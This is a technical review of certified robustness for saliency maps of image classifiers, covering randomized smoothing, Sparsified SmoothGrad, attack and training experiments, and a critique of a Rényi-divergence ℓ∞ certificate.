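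Researchers have long recognised that the computation smoothing requires is an obstacle for classifiers. Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023) concluded in their survey *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* that most refinements of the method add computation. They also warned about pruning or compressing the network to speed it up, because the theoretical guarantee may not hold for the changed model. The same warning applies to saliency maps, since a certificate for the compressed network's maps does not cover the original network's maps.

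Early stopping carries over most easily. A user who draws a fixed number of copies and narrowly misses the desired certificate cannot draw more and test again, because each test adds a chance of error. Voráček uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that all hold at once however long sampling continues. One version checks the estimates only when the number of copies reaches a power of two, and gives the check at 2^k copies a fraction 1/(k(k + 1)) of the total error probability.

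With Hoeffding's inequality and the union over features, this schedule raises c at 8,192 copies from 0.031 to 0.036, but easy cases finish much sooner. If the sampled averages in the example stayed at the values listed, a user would have a certificate of 2 of 3 after 256 copies, while certifying full overlap would still take 8,192. Voráček derives confidence sequences for votes of 0 or 1, but he points to related methods for any variable between 0 and 1, which would cover scaled gradient maps.

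In *RRISE*, Park and colleagues train a second network, the surrogate, to predict the smoothed class probabilities from the unperturbed image in one forward pass, instead of estimating them by sampling for each new image. They compare its predictions with sampled estimates on a separate set of images and derive a single safety margin to subtract from later predictions. In image classification, the method came within 0.84 percentage points of the certified accuracy from ordinary sampling with up to 10,000 copies. The computation it saved made up for the initial computation after about 100,000 images.

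Park and colleagues need to predict only one top-class probability, but a saliency version would have to predict 150,528 averages, with a margin that covers the largest error anywhere in the map. This is possible in principle, but the margin could easily exceed the gaps between features. The guarantee would then hold only for most images drawn from the same source as the calibration images, and an image altered by an attacker does not come from that source.

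The method in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* does not extend to saliency maps. It approximates the effect of noise on the class scores by treating the network's internal features as a linear function of the input near x. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, this reduced the computation needed for certification by nearly a factor of ten. But the gradient of a linear function is the same everywhere, so under this approximation every noisy copy would have the same saliency map, and the calculation would leave out the changes that a saliency certificate has to bound.

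Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, relax the guarantee itself. Their proxy approves an image if the network's score on a single noisy copy exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold by running the compute-intensive certificate on a few hundred unlabelled calibration images. Across many future images, this limits the share that the proxy approves even though a perturbation has changed the label. The guarantee holds even if the images given to the proxy have been attacked, because the proof requires only their unperturbed originals to come from the same source as the calibration images.

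On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, the proxy certified 56% of images, compared with 70% for ordinary smoothing. The measured rate of wrong approvals was 2.3%, below the tolerated 5%. The certificate took one forward pass instead of 1,950, but finding the label by majority vote took another 50.

Their argument would probably extend to saliency maps if "the overlap fell below i" replaced "the label changed" and the top-K certificate served as the slow test. Calibration on 200 images would take about 1.6 million gradients. After that, the proxy would save less computation than it does for labels, because it speeds up only the certificate. The user still needs the map, and estimating its 150,528 averages accurately takes far more noisy copies than a majority vote. The proxy would also have to predict the whole map's stability from one noisy copy, and the confidence score they use for labels may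 not do that.

### What the certificate guarantees

The result of Levine and colleagues compares the sampled map at the user's input with the population map at any input within the radius. Distance is symmetric, so either input may be the altered one. If an attacker has changed an image by at most ρ before the user receives it, the user can compute a certificate at the altered image that limits how far its sampled map can differ from the population map of the original.

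The same number applies to two population maps. If every average is within c of its estimate, the i-th largest average is also within c of the i-th largest estimate. The condition on the sampled map therefore implies the condition on the population map at x.

Two sampled maps need a further allowance. Someone who computes a map of the altered image from new noisy copies gets another sampling error of up to c for each feature, and this error can reverse an order that holds in the population map. The lower limit on the higher feature and the upper limit on the lower feature must then stay apart by another 2c at the altered image:

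Φ(Φ⁻¹(h̃_[i] − c) − ρ/σ) − c ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(h̃_[2K−i+1] + c) + ρ/σ) + c.

To keep the total chance of error at 5%, each map can have a 2.5% chance, which raises c only slightly, to 0.032. In the example with 8,192 copies, the left side at i = 3 is 0.427 and the right side is 0.471, so the condition for full overlap fails and the certificate drops to 2 of 3.

This version also requires the attacker to choose the perturbation before the new noise is drawn, an assumption Zargarbashi and colleagues state explicitly for their proxy. If software always reused the same noise, an attacker who knew it could search for an image whose noisy copies, made with that noise, give a misleading average. The guarantee about population maps does not have this weakness, because its only randomness comes from sampling the copies of x, and it covers all neighbours of x at once.

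The probability p describes the random noise, not the share of perturbations that are harmless. The certificate holds for every perturbation within the radius if the estimates at x are accurate, but may be wrong otherwise. Among separate 95% certificates for 100 images, up to five could fail on average, although the real number is probably lower because the inequalities are loose.

A certified overlap also does not determine which features stay in the top K. In the example at ρ = 0.15, the population map has a certificate of 2 of 3. Features 3 and 4 could both overtake feature 2, making the new top three features 1, 3 and 4, which keeps two of the original three but loses the one ranked second. The overlap is therefore of limited help to a doctor who wants to know whether a particular bright spot is reliable. Anani and colleagues describe such bounds on the whole image as hard to interpret,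 which is one of their reasons for certifying pixels individually.

The top-K certificate does not protect the predicted label either, because it does not account for how the network classifies the noisy copies. A perturbation could change the prediction while leaving the map almost unchanged.

Levine and colleagues define the map of each noisy copy as the gradient of its largest class score. If noise makes the network mistake some copies of a dog for a cat, those copies contribute explanations of "cat" to the average. The certificate remains valid, because the theorem covers any scores between 0 and 1, but the averaged map then mixes explanations of different predictions.

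A user can avoid the mixture by choosing one class in advance, for example by majority vote over a few separate noisy copies, and taking the gradient of that class's score in every copy. The certificate then applies to maps for the same class at x and x̃. But if the software chooses the class again at x̃ and picks a different one, the certificate does not cover the map displayed there.

Ruling this out also requires a label certificate, which can reuse the forward passes from the gradient computations because each one shows how the network classifies that copy. For σ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.03, the majority label is safe if the chosen class has a probability of more than Φ(0.15), or about 0.56. With 8,192 copies and a 1% chance of error, the network must assign about 57% of the copies to that class. Leaving the other 4% chance of error for the map changes c by less than 0.001. *Bridging the Theoretical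 Gap in Randomized Smoothing* points out that comparing the two leading classes can sometimes still certify the label when no class receives more than half the votes. The guarantee covers only the label chosen by majority vote, so the network's prediction on the image without noise may still change.

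## Sparsified SmoothGrad: construction and measurements

The procedure for certifying an overlap accepts any map whose entries lie between 0 and 1. The simplest way to get such entries is to divide the gradient magnitudes of each noisy copy by their maximum. Levine and colleagues call the average of these maps scaled SmoothGrad. Its certificates on ImageNet photographs were vacuous, so they developed Sparsified SmoothGrad.

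### Why scaled SmoothGrad gets vacuous certificates

A few pixels in a gradient map usually have far larger values than the rest. Smilkov and colleagues found that these outliers could make a displayed map almost entirely black, and that capping values at the 99th percentile was enough to prevent it. Dividing by the largest entry likewise leaves nearly every score close to 0 and shrinks the differences between scores in proportion.

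With 8,192 noisy copies of an ImageNet photograph, the sampling error c is 0.031, so two averages must differ by at least 0.062 before their order can be certified at any radius. Suppose five colour values from such a photograph have the following gradient magnitudes, and each of the four rows occurs in a quarter of the noisy copies.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of type 1 | 100 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
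| Copies of type 2 | 80 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Copies of type 3 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Copies of type 4 | 120 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Average after dividing by the largest entry | 1.000 | 0.065 | 0.058 | 0.026 | 0.018 |
| Average after setting the top three to 1 and the rest to 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

C ranks above D in three quarters of the copies, but their scaled averages differ by only 0.031, half the required gap. With exact averages and σ = 0.2, the pairwise theorem would certify their order up to a radius of 0.036, so sampling error prevents certification here. Separating C from D even at a radius of zero would take about 33,000 copies.

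Some of this difficulty comes from Hoeffding's inequality. The empirical Bernstein inequality uses the variance of the scores and would reduce c to about 0.006 for C and D. That would certify their order at a radius of zero, but still not at 0.03.

Squaring the gradients makes the crowding worse, because a score of 0.1 becomes 0.01. The squared averages of C and D differ by only 0.003, and separating them with Hoeffding's inequality would take about 3.5 million copies. Levine and colleagues tested a squared version called Quadratic SmoothGrad and credited it to Smilkov and colleagues. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) instead describes it as an unpublished variant that is the default in the open-source SmoothGrad code.

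The best certificate for the scaled squared version was 0.00023, at σ = 0.2. Levine and colleagues set K to about 30,100, a fifth of the 150,528 colour values, so this certificate guarantees that only about 7 of the original top K values stay in the top K. Two unrelated maps would share about 6,000 of their top K values by chance.

Like both of these versions, Sparsified SmoothGrad removes the gradients' signs before averaging, so its certificate does not cover the original SmoothGrad map. Shifting signed scores into the range from 0 to 1 would satisfy the theorem, but dividing by the largest entry would crowd the scores together just as badly.

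### Keeping only the top entries

Sparsified SmoothGrad replaces the magnitudes in each noisy copy with 1s and 0s before averaging. Let g(x) be the map of gradient magnitudes at x, and let g_[m](x) be its m-th largest entry. For a kept fraction τ, the sparsified map is

g_i^[τ](x) = 1 if g_i(x) ≥ g_[τn](x), and 0 otherwise,

with τn rounded up to a whole number. If τ = 0.1, each noisy copy of an ImageNet photograph gives a 1 to 15,053 of its 150,528 colour values. A single pixel can receive up to three of these 1s, one for each colour channel.

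The average over q noisy copies is then a frequency:

h̃_i(x) = (number of copies in which feature i is among the top τn) / q.

In the table, where τ is 0.6, C is in the top three in 75% of the copies and D in 25%. Their averages are now 0.5 apart, and with 8,192 copies their order is certified up to a radius of 0.116.

The outlier A now counts no more than any other feature in the top group. A noisy copy with unusually steep gradients also has no more influence than the others, because multiplying its whole map by a constant does not change the ranking. Squaring the magnitudes does not change the ranking either, so this method has no separate squared version. However, each copy's map no longer records the size of a derivative. Anani and colleagues later used the same thresholding to divide a map's pixels into two classes, and they certify each pixel separately.

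The kept fraction also fixes the sum of the averages. Each copy contributes τn ones (ignoring ties at the cutoff), so the n averages add up to τn. This limits how many features can have the high averages that a certificate requires. At σ = 0.2, ρ = 0.03 and q = 8,192, the feature at rank i must have an average of at least 0.089, because otherwise its lowered value falls below zero. At most τn/0.089 features can have an average that high. For τ = 0.01 this is 11% of all features, so with K at 20% of features the certified overlap cannot exceed 56%, however stable the network's gradients are.

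A large τ causes the opposite problem. As τ approaches 1, nearly every feature is in the top group of nearly every copy, so the averages cluster near 1.

A simple model shows how the certificate depends on τ and on how well the noisy copies agree. Suppose that the ranking in each copy follows the score √r · s_i + √(1 − r) · z_i, where s_i is fixed for each feature and z_i is new in each copy. Both come from a standard normal distribution, so r is the correlation between the scores in two noisy copies. Feature i is then in the top τ with frequency

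h̄_i = Φ((√r · s_i − Φ⁻¹(1 − τ)) / √(1 − r)).

For K = 0.2n, σ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.03, the top-K condition gives these certified overlaps:

| Correlation r | Exact averages, any τ | 8,192 copies, τ = 0.01 | 8,192 copies, τ = 0.1 | 8,192 copies, τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 79% | 12% | 63% | 68% |
| 0.1 | 42% | under 1% | 12% | 18% |

With exact averages, τ has no effect in this model, because changing it shifts Φ⁻¹(h̄) by the same amount for every feature. With sampled averages, τ matters only because sampling error is harder to overcome when the averages are near 0 or 1. The correlation matters in every column, so the certificate depends on how well the noisy copies agree. Real gradients do not follow this model exactly, and the percentages are illustrations rather than predictions for any network.

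### The relaxed version

Sparsification makes each copy's map a step function, which has no useful derivatives. Some applications need derivatives, including attacks that search for a damaging perturbation by following them. Levine and colleagues therefore also define Relaxed Sparsified SmoothGrad, which has a clipping fraction γ as well as the kept fraction τ:

- An entry below g_[τn](x) becomes 0.
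- An entry of at least g_[γn](x) becomes 1.
- Any entry in between becomes g_i(x) / g_[γn](x).

Setting γ = τ gives Sparsified SmoothGrad. When γ = 0, the divisor is the largest entry, so the result is scaled SmoothGrad with the smaller entries removed. If τ is also 1, no entries are removed and the result is scaled SmoothGrad.

On ImageNet, the certificates with γ = 0 were nearly vacuous. With γ = 0.01, which clips about 1,500 colour values per copy, they were only slightly worse than those of Sparsified SmoothGrad. Clipping the top of the map therefore produces most of the improvement, and setting the lower entries to zero is not enough by itself.

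The same pattern appears in the table of five features. Keeping the top three entries but dividing by the largest leaves C and D only 0.043 apart, which is still too close. Clipping the top two entries to 1 and dividing the third by the second largest gives averages of 0.66 for C and 0.17 for D, a gap of 0.49, which is almost as wide as under full sparsification.

A γ of 0.01 gives the same 99th-percentile cap that Smilkov and colleagues applied once, to the finished map, for display. The certificate requires clipping the scores in each noisy copy before averaging, because an unclipped outlier would compress the other scores in that copy.

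### The median-rank theorem

The top-K certificate counts how many features stay near the top without identifying them. Levine and colleagues also prove a guarantee for individual features, based on a feature's median rank across the noisy copies. Write

L̂(z) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(z − c) − 2ρ/σ) − c

for the lowered value with the allowance for sampling error. The certified rank of feature i is the smallest k for which

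L̂(h̃_i(x)) ≥ h̃_[k](x).

If this holds, feature i scores at least as high as every feature ranked k or lower at every input within distance ρ, so, ties aside, it cannot fall below rank k in the population map at those inputs. As before, the guarantee holds with probability at least p over the sampled noise.

The theorem applies to Sparsified SmoothGrad. If the median rank of feature i over the q noisy copies is at most τn, then its certified rank is at most

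τn / L̂(1/2),

with τn and the result rounded up.

The proof deals first with feature i and then with its competitors. If feature i has a median rank within τn, it is in the top group in at least half of the copies. It scores 1 in each of them, so h̃_i is at least 1/2. Because L̂ increases with its argument, L̂(h̃_i) is at least L̂(1/2).

For the competitors, let M be the number of features whose averages exceed L̂(1/2). Their averages add up to more than M · L̂(1/2), but all n averages add up to only τn, so M must be smaller than τn / L̂(1/2). The next feature in the ranking has an average of at most L̂(1/2), so feature i is certified to stay at or above that feature and every feature ranked below it.

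For σ = 0.2, ρ = 0.03, q = 8,192 and the size of an ImageNet photograph, the calculation is

L̂(1/2) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.469) − 0.30) − 0.031 ≈ 0.322.

Since 1/0.322 is about 3.1, a feature whose median rank is within τn has a certified rank of at most about 3.1τn. For τ = 0.1, a feature whose median rank across the noisy copies is in the top 10% must stay in about the top 31% of the averaged map.

Without perturbation or sampling error, the multiplier would be 2, because up to 2τn features can score 1 in half of the copies. The perturbation raises it to 2.6, and the sampling error accounts for the rest. Levine and colleagues use the limiting value of 2 to suggest setting τ = K/(2n), which is 0.1 when K = 0.2n. At ρ = 0.03 with 8,192 copies, that τ is not quite small enough to keep such features in the top K, and the theorem requires a τ of about 0.064.

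With that smaller τ, every feature whose median rank is in the top 6.4% stays in the top 20%. If there are m such features, the overlap is at least m, but m may be very small if the noise scrambles the rankings. Since m is at most 2τn, this method cannot certify an overlap above about 64% of K. The top-K certificate uses all the measured averages and can certify a larger overlap on a particular image.

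The bound on the certified rank is the same for every image, so a user can choose τ before computing a single gradient. The general form of the theorem allows any non-negative score f(j) that depends only on a feature's rank j in a copy and never increases as the rank gets worse. For a feature with a median rank of at most T, the certified rank is then at most

(f(1) + f(2) + … + f(n)) / L̂(f(T)/2).

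Sparsification minimizes this bound. The top T ranks must all score at least f(T), and scoring them all exactly 1 and the others 0 adds nothing to the numerator beyond this minimum. Suppose instead that the scores fall evenly from 1 at the top rank to almost 0 at the bottom. With the settings above and T at 10% of the features, the bound is about 1.8n, which is useless because there are only n ranks.

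### Certificates on ImageNet

In 2019, Levine and colleagues tested the certificates on ResNet-50, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet. They used 64 photographs from the ImageNet validation set and 8,192 noisy copies of each, with K = 0.2n and ρ = 0.03 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

Sparsified SmoothGrad received considerably larger certificates than scaled SmoothGrad, whose certificates remained vacuous even with 8,192 copies. Levine and colleagues compared several values of τ, and the relaxed version with γ = 0.01 gave similar results. The proof can therefore give informative guarantees for a network and an image of realistic size. The network and images were the same throughout, so the improvement comes from how the method scores each noisy copy.

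The curves show a percentile of the certificates, not the average or the minimum. The caption says that 60% of the images (about 38 of 64) had a guarantee at least as strong as the one shown. An appendix instead calls the lines the 60th percentile of the calculated certificate, a value that, by the usual definition, only about 40% of the images (about 26) reach. Either way, a sizeable share of the images had weaker guarantees than the curves show.

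The small sample adds uncertainty about this percentile's value in the wider population of images. The error bars show a 95% confidence interval, which runs from the 48th to the 72nd percentile of the sample. They reflect variation between photographs, whereas the 95% confidence in each certificate concerns the noise drawn for that photograph.

### How large a perturbation of 0.03 is

The certified radius in this experiment, 0.03, is very small for a photograph with 150,528 colour values. Within that radius, an attacker could change a single value by about 7.7 levels on the scale from 0 to 255, or change all of them equally by only 0.02 of a level each.

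Ordinary image files store colour values as whole levels, so they cannot contain that evenly spread perturbation. An attacker who must produce such a file from an image that also uses whole levels can change at most 58 of the 150,528 colour values, by one level each, because √58/255 is just under 0.03.

Routine processing changes an image by much more than the radius. Rounding a photograph's continuous pixel values to whole levels typically produces an error with an ℓ2 length of about 0.44, or 15 times the radius. Ghorbani and colleagues allowed perturbations of up to 8 levels on every value, which can be about 400 times as long as the radius.

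The same averages also give certificates at larger radii, up to a limit. Even if one feature is in the top group of every noisy copy and another is in none, the formula with Hoeffding's inequality can certify their order only up to a radius of σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − c). At σ = 0.2 with 8,192 copies, this is about 0.37, equivalent to changing every value by about a quarter of a level. More noise raises the limit but hides more of the photograph and may make the rankings less consistent.

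### Attacks on CIFAR-10

Levine and colleagues attacked saliency maps for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32-pixel photographs, to obtain an upper bound on the worst-case overlap. They trained ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, and measured the overlap on 144 images for K = n/4, which is 768 of the 3,072 colour values.

The paper's attack adapts the method of Ghorbani and colleagues to the ℓ2 norm. It is designed to lower the combined score of the K features that ranked highest in the original map.

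1. Draw a random perturbation of length ρ, add it to the image and clip the result to the allowed pixel values. Repeat until the label is the same as that of the original image.
2. Compute the direction in which the combined score of the original top K falls fastest, and take a first step of length ρ in that direction.
3. If the result is outside the ball of radius ρ, move it back to the surface, then clip the pixel values again.
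4. If the label has changed, halve the step and try again from the previous point.
5. Continue with steps whose size factor shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of steps taken.
6. Restart from new random points and keep the image with the lowest combined score.

The experiments used 20 steps per run, up to five runs, and at most 100 random draws in total for the starting points. The original attack changes every pixel value by the same amount at each step, which suits a limit on the largest change. This version changes the values that affect the score most by larger amounts, which is more efficient under an ℓ2 limit. Halving the step lets the attack come very close to a boundary between labels without crossing it.

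Levine and colleagues attacked the relaxed version with τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, because the fully sparsified maps have no usable derivatives. They computed the attack on a substitute ResNet-18 with softplus in place of ReLU, then measured its effect on the original network. (An appendix says "SoftMax" instead of SoftPlus, presumably by mistake.) They trained the substitute separately, with its own weights, whereas Ghorbani and colleagues had only replaced the ReLUs with softplus in the network under attack. The attack used only 512 noisy copies, while the maps it targeted averaged 8,192.

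Relaxed Sparsified SmoothGrad kept significantly more of its top features under this attack than SmoothGrad did. It did about as well as Quadratic SmoothGrad with the same number of noisy copies, even though Quadratic SmoothGrad had the worst certificates on ImageNet. A vacuous certificate is therefore not evidence that a map is fragile, and sparsification may improve the provable guarantee more than the map's actual stability.

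For large perturbations, the certified overlap was well below the overlap that remained after the attack. Levine and colleagues concluded that the certificate appeared loose there. The proof has to allow for functions much worse than a real network's saliency map, but the attack may also have missed more damaging perturbations. Misleading directions from the substitute network or errors from the smaller number of copies would leave the overlap too high. The true worst case lies between the two results, and the experiment cannot determine how much of the gap comes from a loose certificate and how much from a weak attack.

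The two results also cover different sets of perturbations, because only the attack has to preserve the label. Levine and colleagues left out cases where the attack failed, which happens when none of the random starting points keeps the original label. These images are probably close to a boundary between labels, where the maps may be less stable than average.

An attacker could do without a substitute network. Averaging over Gaussian noise makes the population map smooth even when each copy's map contains only 0s and 1s. The attacker can estimate the slope of each average from the scores and the noise that produced them, using the formula behind Salman and colleagues' proof. This would target the actual network and the fully sparsified map, although the estimates would be noisy and might need many copies at every step. Later certified robustness comparisons used other attacks, and *Certifiably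 Robust Interpretation via Renyi Differential Privacy* (2021) claims better results than Sparsified SmoothGrad under an ℓ∞ attack.

### Training on the maps themselves

Levine and colleagues also proposed a defence that changes the network instead of averaging its maps. They tested it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 pixels. During training, the ℓ2 attack finds a perturbed image x̃ for each training image x, and the network learns to minimise

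classification loss + λ · ‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖₂².

The added term penalises changes to the saliency map, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty encourages gradients that change less around the training images. The entries of the maps in this formula are scaled to between 0 and 1, so shrinking all the gradients does not alone reduce the penalty.

The network was a small convolutional classifier with softplus activations, so the attack could use its second derivatives directly. Levine and colleagues trained it on 48,000 images for 30 epochs (passes through the training set) and attacked it after every batch. They then evaluated it on the whole test set, with K = n/4.

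Larger values of λ made the saliency maps significantly more robust to the attack. Classification accuracy fell only slightly, even for very large λ, and Levine and colleagues judged that the maps of unaltered digits also looked better.

The improvement has no certificate, and the test used the same attack algorithm as the training. A network can learn to resist one attack while remaining vulnerable to another, so the measured overlap is only an upper bound on the worst-case overlap averaged over the test images. The measurement is still useful evidence because this attack had direct access to the network's derivatives, and so had more information to work with than the attack on CIFAR-10.

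The perturbations were also much larger than any in the ImageNet certificates. Their length was up to 10 standard deviations of pixel intensity, or about 3.1 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly, changes each of the 784 pixels by about 28 levels out of 255. Certifying the order of even two features at that radius with 8,192 copies and Hoeffding's inequality would require a noise level σ of about 1.6 times the range from black to white, which would leave hardly any of the digit visible in the noisy copies.

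Levine and colleagues tested the two defences separately, but a user could also smooth the maps of a network trained in this way. The training might make the noisy copies agree more closely on which features rank highest. The frequencies would then move towards 0 and 1, improving the certificate without changing the proof. This is uncertain, because the training makes the maps consistent under perturbations chosen by an attack, while the certificate depends on consistency under random noise.

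## The Rényi-divergence certificate and its ℓ∞ claim

Levine and colleagues limited the ℓ2 norm of a perturbation, but the original attack of Ghorbani and colleagues limits its ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single value. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proposed a smoothing method, Rényi-Robust-Smooth, with a certificate for every ℓd norm with d ≥ 1, including ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The ℓ2 certificate is valid after some corrections, though in the example below it is weaker than the one from the pairwise theorem. The ℓ∞ certificate is not valid for images of ordinary size.

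### Fixed scores for ranks

Where Sparsified SmoothGrad scores each rank 1 or 0, Liu and colleagues allow any list of scores v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … ≥ v_n that adds up to 1. In each noisy copy, the feature at rank j receives v_j, and the final map is the average of these scores over all copies. In the population map, the score of feature i is

m_i = v₁·p_i1 + v₂·p_i2 + … + v_n·p_in,

where p_ij is the probability that feature i has rank j in a noisy copy. Giving 1/(τn) to each of the top τn ranks and 0 to the others reproduces Sparsified SmoothGrad, apart from a constant factor.

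In their experiments, the scores fall gradually along an S-shaped curve:

v_j is proportional to 1 / (1 + e^(η(j − k*))), with η = 0.0001,

where k* is the rank at the middle of the curve. If k* were 2,500, the feature at rank 12,500 would still score almost half as much as the top feature.

Liu and colleagues also use different noise, drawn from the generalized normal distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−(|z|/s)^b). Setting b = 1 gives Laplace noise and b = 2 gives Gaussian noise. Larger values of b give the density a flatter top and steeper sides, bringing it closer to uniform noise. The user chooses b to suit the norm: 1 for ℓ1, 2 for norms up to ℓ2, and the next even number for higher norms, up to a cap near ln n. For an image of n = 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels, the rule gives a cap of 12, although the experiments used 10.

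### From noise to averaged scores

For two probability distributions P and Q and an order α > 1, the Rényi divergence is

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln E[(P(z)/Q(z))^α],

where E is the average over draws z from Q. The divergence is zero if P and Q are identical. A higher order gives more weight to outcomes that are much likelier under P than under Q. As α falls to 1, the formula becomes the average of ln(P/Q) over draws from P, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. As α grows without limit, it becomes the largest value of ln(P/Q), which corresponds to the parameter β in the guarantee of Lecuyer and colleagues when γ is zero.

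For Gaussian noise and a perturbation of ℓ2 length L, the calculation is short:

E[(P/Q)^α] = exp(α(α − 1)L²/2σ²).

Taking the logarithm and dividing by α − 1 gives a divergence of αL²/2σ² between the noisy copies of x and those of x̃.

Processing the noisy copies cannot increase this divergence, so any network's outputs for two distributions of images are no easier to tell apart than the images were. The same limit therefore applies to the ranks of features in the noisy maps.

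The last part of this step goes from ranks to averages. Since the scores add up to 1, the averaged map is itself a probability distribution over features. To draw a feature from it, take a noisy copy, pick rank j with probability v_j, and return the feature at that rank. Feature i comes up with probability m_i. This draw is one more way of processing the noisy image, so with m̃ for the map at x̃,

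D_α(m‖m̃) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln Σ m_i^α / m̃_i^(α−1) ≤ αL²/2σ².

Liu and colleagues reach the same limit with an inequality for sums of fractions, but their definition of the Rényi divergence has a product over features where the proof requires a sum. With a product, the map (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) would have a divergence of −6.03 from itself at α = 2 instead of zero. On a map with thousands of small scores, the product would be so close to zero that nearly any change would pass. The appendix uses the sum, so the product looks like a misprint.

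### From averaged scores to a top-K overlap

The remaining step finds the smallest divergence that could break a promised overlap. To leave fewer than i of the top K features in place, a perturbation must replace at least r = K − i + 1 of them. The cheapest way is to lower the features at the last r ranks inside the top K and raise those at the first r ranks outside it until they meet. Let S be the set of these 2r ranks. Liu and colleagues put the required divergence at

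ε* = −ln(2r · M + the sum of m_i over ranks outside S),

where M is a kind of average of the scores in S:

M = (the mean of m_i^(1−α) over S)^(1/(1−α)).

As α falls to 1, M becomes the geometric mean. If the noise allows a divergence of at most ε*, the overlap is safe.

The correct set S runs from rank K − r + 1 to rank K + r. The printed set runs from K − r to K + r + 1, which is 2r + 2 ranks, although the text describes 2r features and the formula divides by 2r. With K = 2 and the four scores above, the printed set covers all four features and ε* grows without limit as α approaches 1, so the theorem would certify full overlap at every radius.

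A subtler error arises when the certificate allows more than one replacement. The proof sets all 2r scores equal, but a feature entering the top set doesn't need its score lowered if it is already above the common level. For the same four scores with both top features replaced, the formula with the corrected set gives a required divergence of 0.2640 at α = 2. Leaving the third feature slightly above the other three achieves the replacement with 0.2634. The difference is tiny here, but the formula overstates the required divergence and so can certify robustness that doesn't hold. A valid certificate should equalize only the scores that have to change.

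### Comparison with the pairwise theorem

Suppose that four features are in the top group in 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of noisy copies, and that K is 2. Each copy has two features in its top group, so dividing by 2 gives the scores 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. For full overlap only the second and third features have to meet. At α close to 1,

ε* = −ln(2√(0.3 × 0.2) + 0.4 + 0.1) = 0.0102.

Setting L²/(2σ²) equal to 0.0102 gives a radius of L = 0.14σ, and no higher Rényi order gives a larger one. The pairwise theorem compares the frequencies 0.6 and 0.4 and certifies full overlap up to a radius of 0.25σ.

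| Certified overlap | Rényi radius | Pairwise radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 0.51σ | 0.84σ |
| 2 of 2 | 0.14σ | 0.25σ |

As before, a construction with half-spaces shows that 0.25σ is the limit for full overlap given only these frequencies. The second feature is in the top group on one side of a flat boundary, and the third is in it on the other side. The first and fourth split the remaining place in the same way along another direction, so every copy has exactly two features in its top group.

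The Rényi bound certifies a smaller radius than it could because it treats the map as a single draw. Each copy has two winners, but the draw returns only one, which discards some of the evidence. In the flat-boundary case, a move of 0.14σ changes the map by a divergence of 0.0032, about a third of the 0.0102 that the proof allows for.

Anani and colleagues list Rényi-Robust-Smooth among the methods that certify only a single number for the whole map, and they object that a small set of unstable pixels can disproportionately affect that number.

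### The ℓ∞ certificate

For norms above ℓ2, Liu and colleagues rely on a lemma about generalized normal noise with an even shape b. It gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence caused by shifting one noisy value by L:

D = (1/Γ(1/b)) · Σ C(b, 2i) · (L/s)^(2i) · Γ((b + 1 − 2i)/b), with i running from 1 to b/2,

where s = σ√(Γ(1/b)/Γ(3/b)), Γ is the gamma function (which extends the factorial to fractions) and C(b, 2i) is the number of ways to choose 2i items from b. The preprint prints these binomial coefficients upside down. Read literally, all of them except the last would be zero.

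With σ = 0.1, b = 10 and L = 0.03, which are close to the experimental settings, the corrected formula gives a divergence of 0.167 for one pixel. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift every pixel by 0.03, and the certificate has to cover that case.

The following calculation does not come from a published source. If the noise in different pixels is independent, the density of a whole noisy image is the product of the densities of its pixels. The logarithm of the density ratio is then a sum over pixels, and so is its average. *Certifiably robust interpretation* (2023), the patent on the method, specifies independent noise for each pixel. For 50,176 pixels the divergence is therefore

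50,176 × 0.167 ≈ 8,400,

and for all three colour values of each pixel it is about 25,000.

Liu and colleagues instead apply the one-pixel value to the whole image. They multiply the size of an ℓ∞ perturbation by e to convert it to the norm that matches the noise, but this only raises the divergence from 0.167 to about 2.7. They justify using the one-pixel value by analogy with Gaussian noise, where this works because the divergence is proportional to L² and the squared shifts add up to the squared ℓ2 length. With shape 10, the L² term still accounts for 86% of the one-pixel value. Summed over the image, this term depends on the perturbation's ℓ2 length, which can grow with √n under an ℓ∞ limit.

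No averaged map could withstand a divergence of 8,400. Every feature's average is at least the lowest score, v_n, so ε* cannot exceed −ln(n·v_n). With η = 0.0001 and 50,176 pixels, this is at most about 5.0 for any K and k*. Even at that maximum, the method could certify a shift of every pixel by at most 0.0008, or a fifth of one level on the scale from 0 to 255.

A large divergence shows only that the proof fails, but a counterexample shows that the certificate itself is wrong. The counterexample is a base map that depends only on the mean pixel value of the noisy copy, ranking the features in one order below a threshold and in the reverse order above it. Adding 0.03 to every pixel raises the mean by 0.03. The noise in the mean of 50,176 pixels has a standard deviation of only 0.1/224, or 0.00045, so the shift is 67 standard deviations. If the threshold is halfway between the mean pixel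 values of x and x̃, practically all noisy copies of x give the first order and practically all noisy copies of x̃ give the reverse. If K is less than half of n, no feature stays in the top K.

Suppose the scores are 1/K for the top K ranks and 0 for the rest. For this base map, a divergence of 0.167 would certify an overlap of about 85%, and a divergence of 2.7 would still certify about 7%. The true overlap is zero, which contradicts the theorem because it covers any base map. A real network's gradient map is unlikely to behave like this and may be far more stable under ℓ∞ attacks, but the certificate does not prove that it is.

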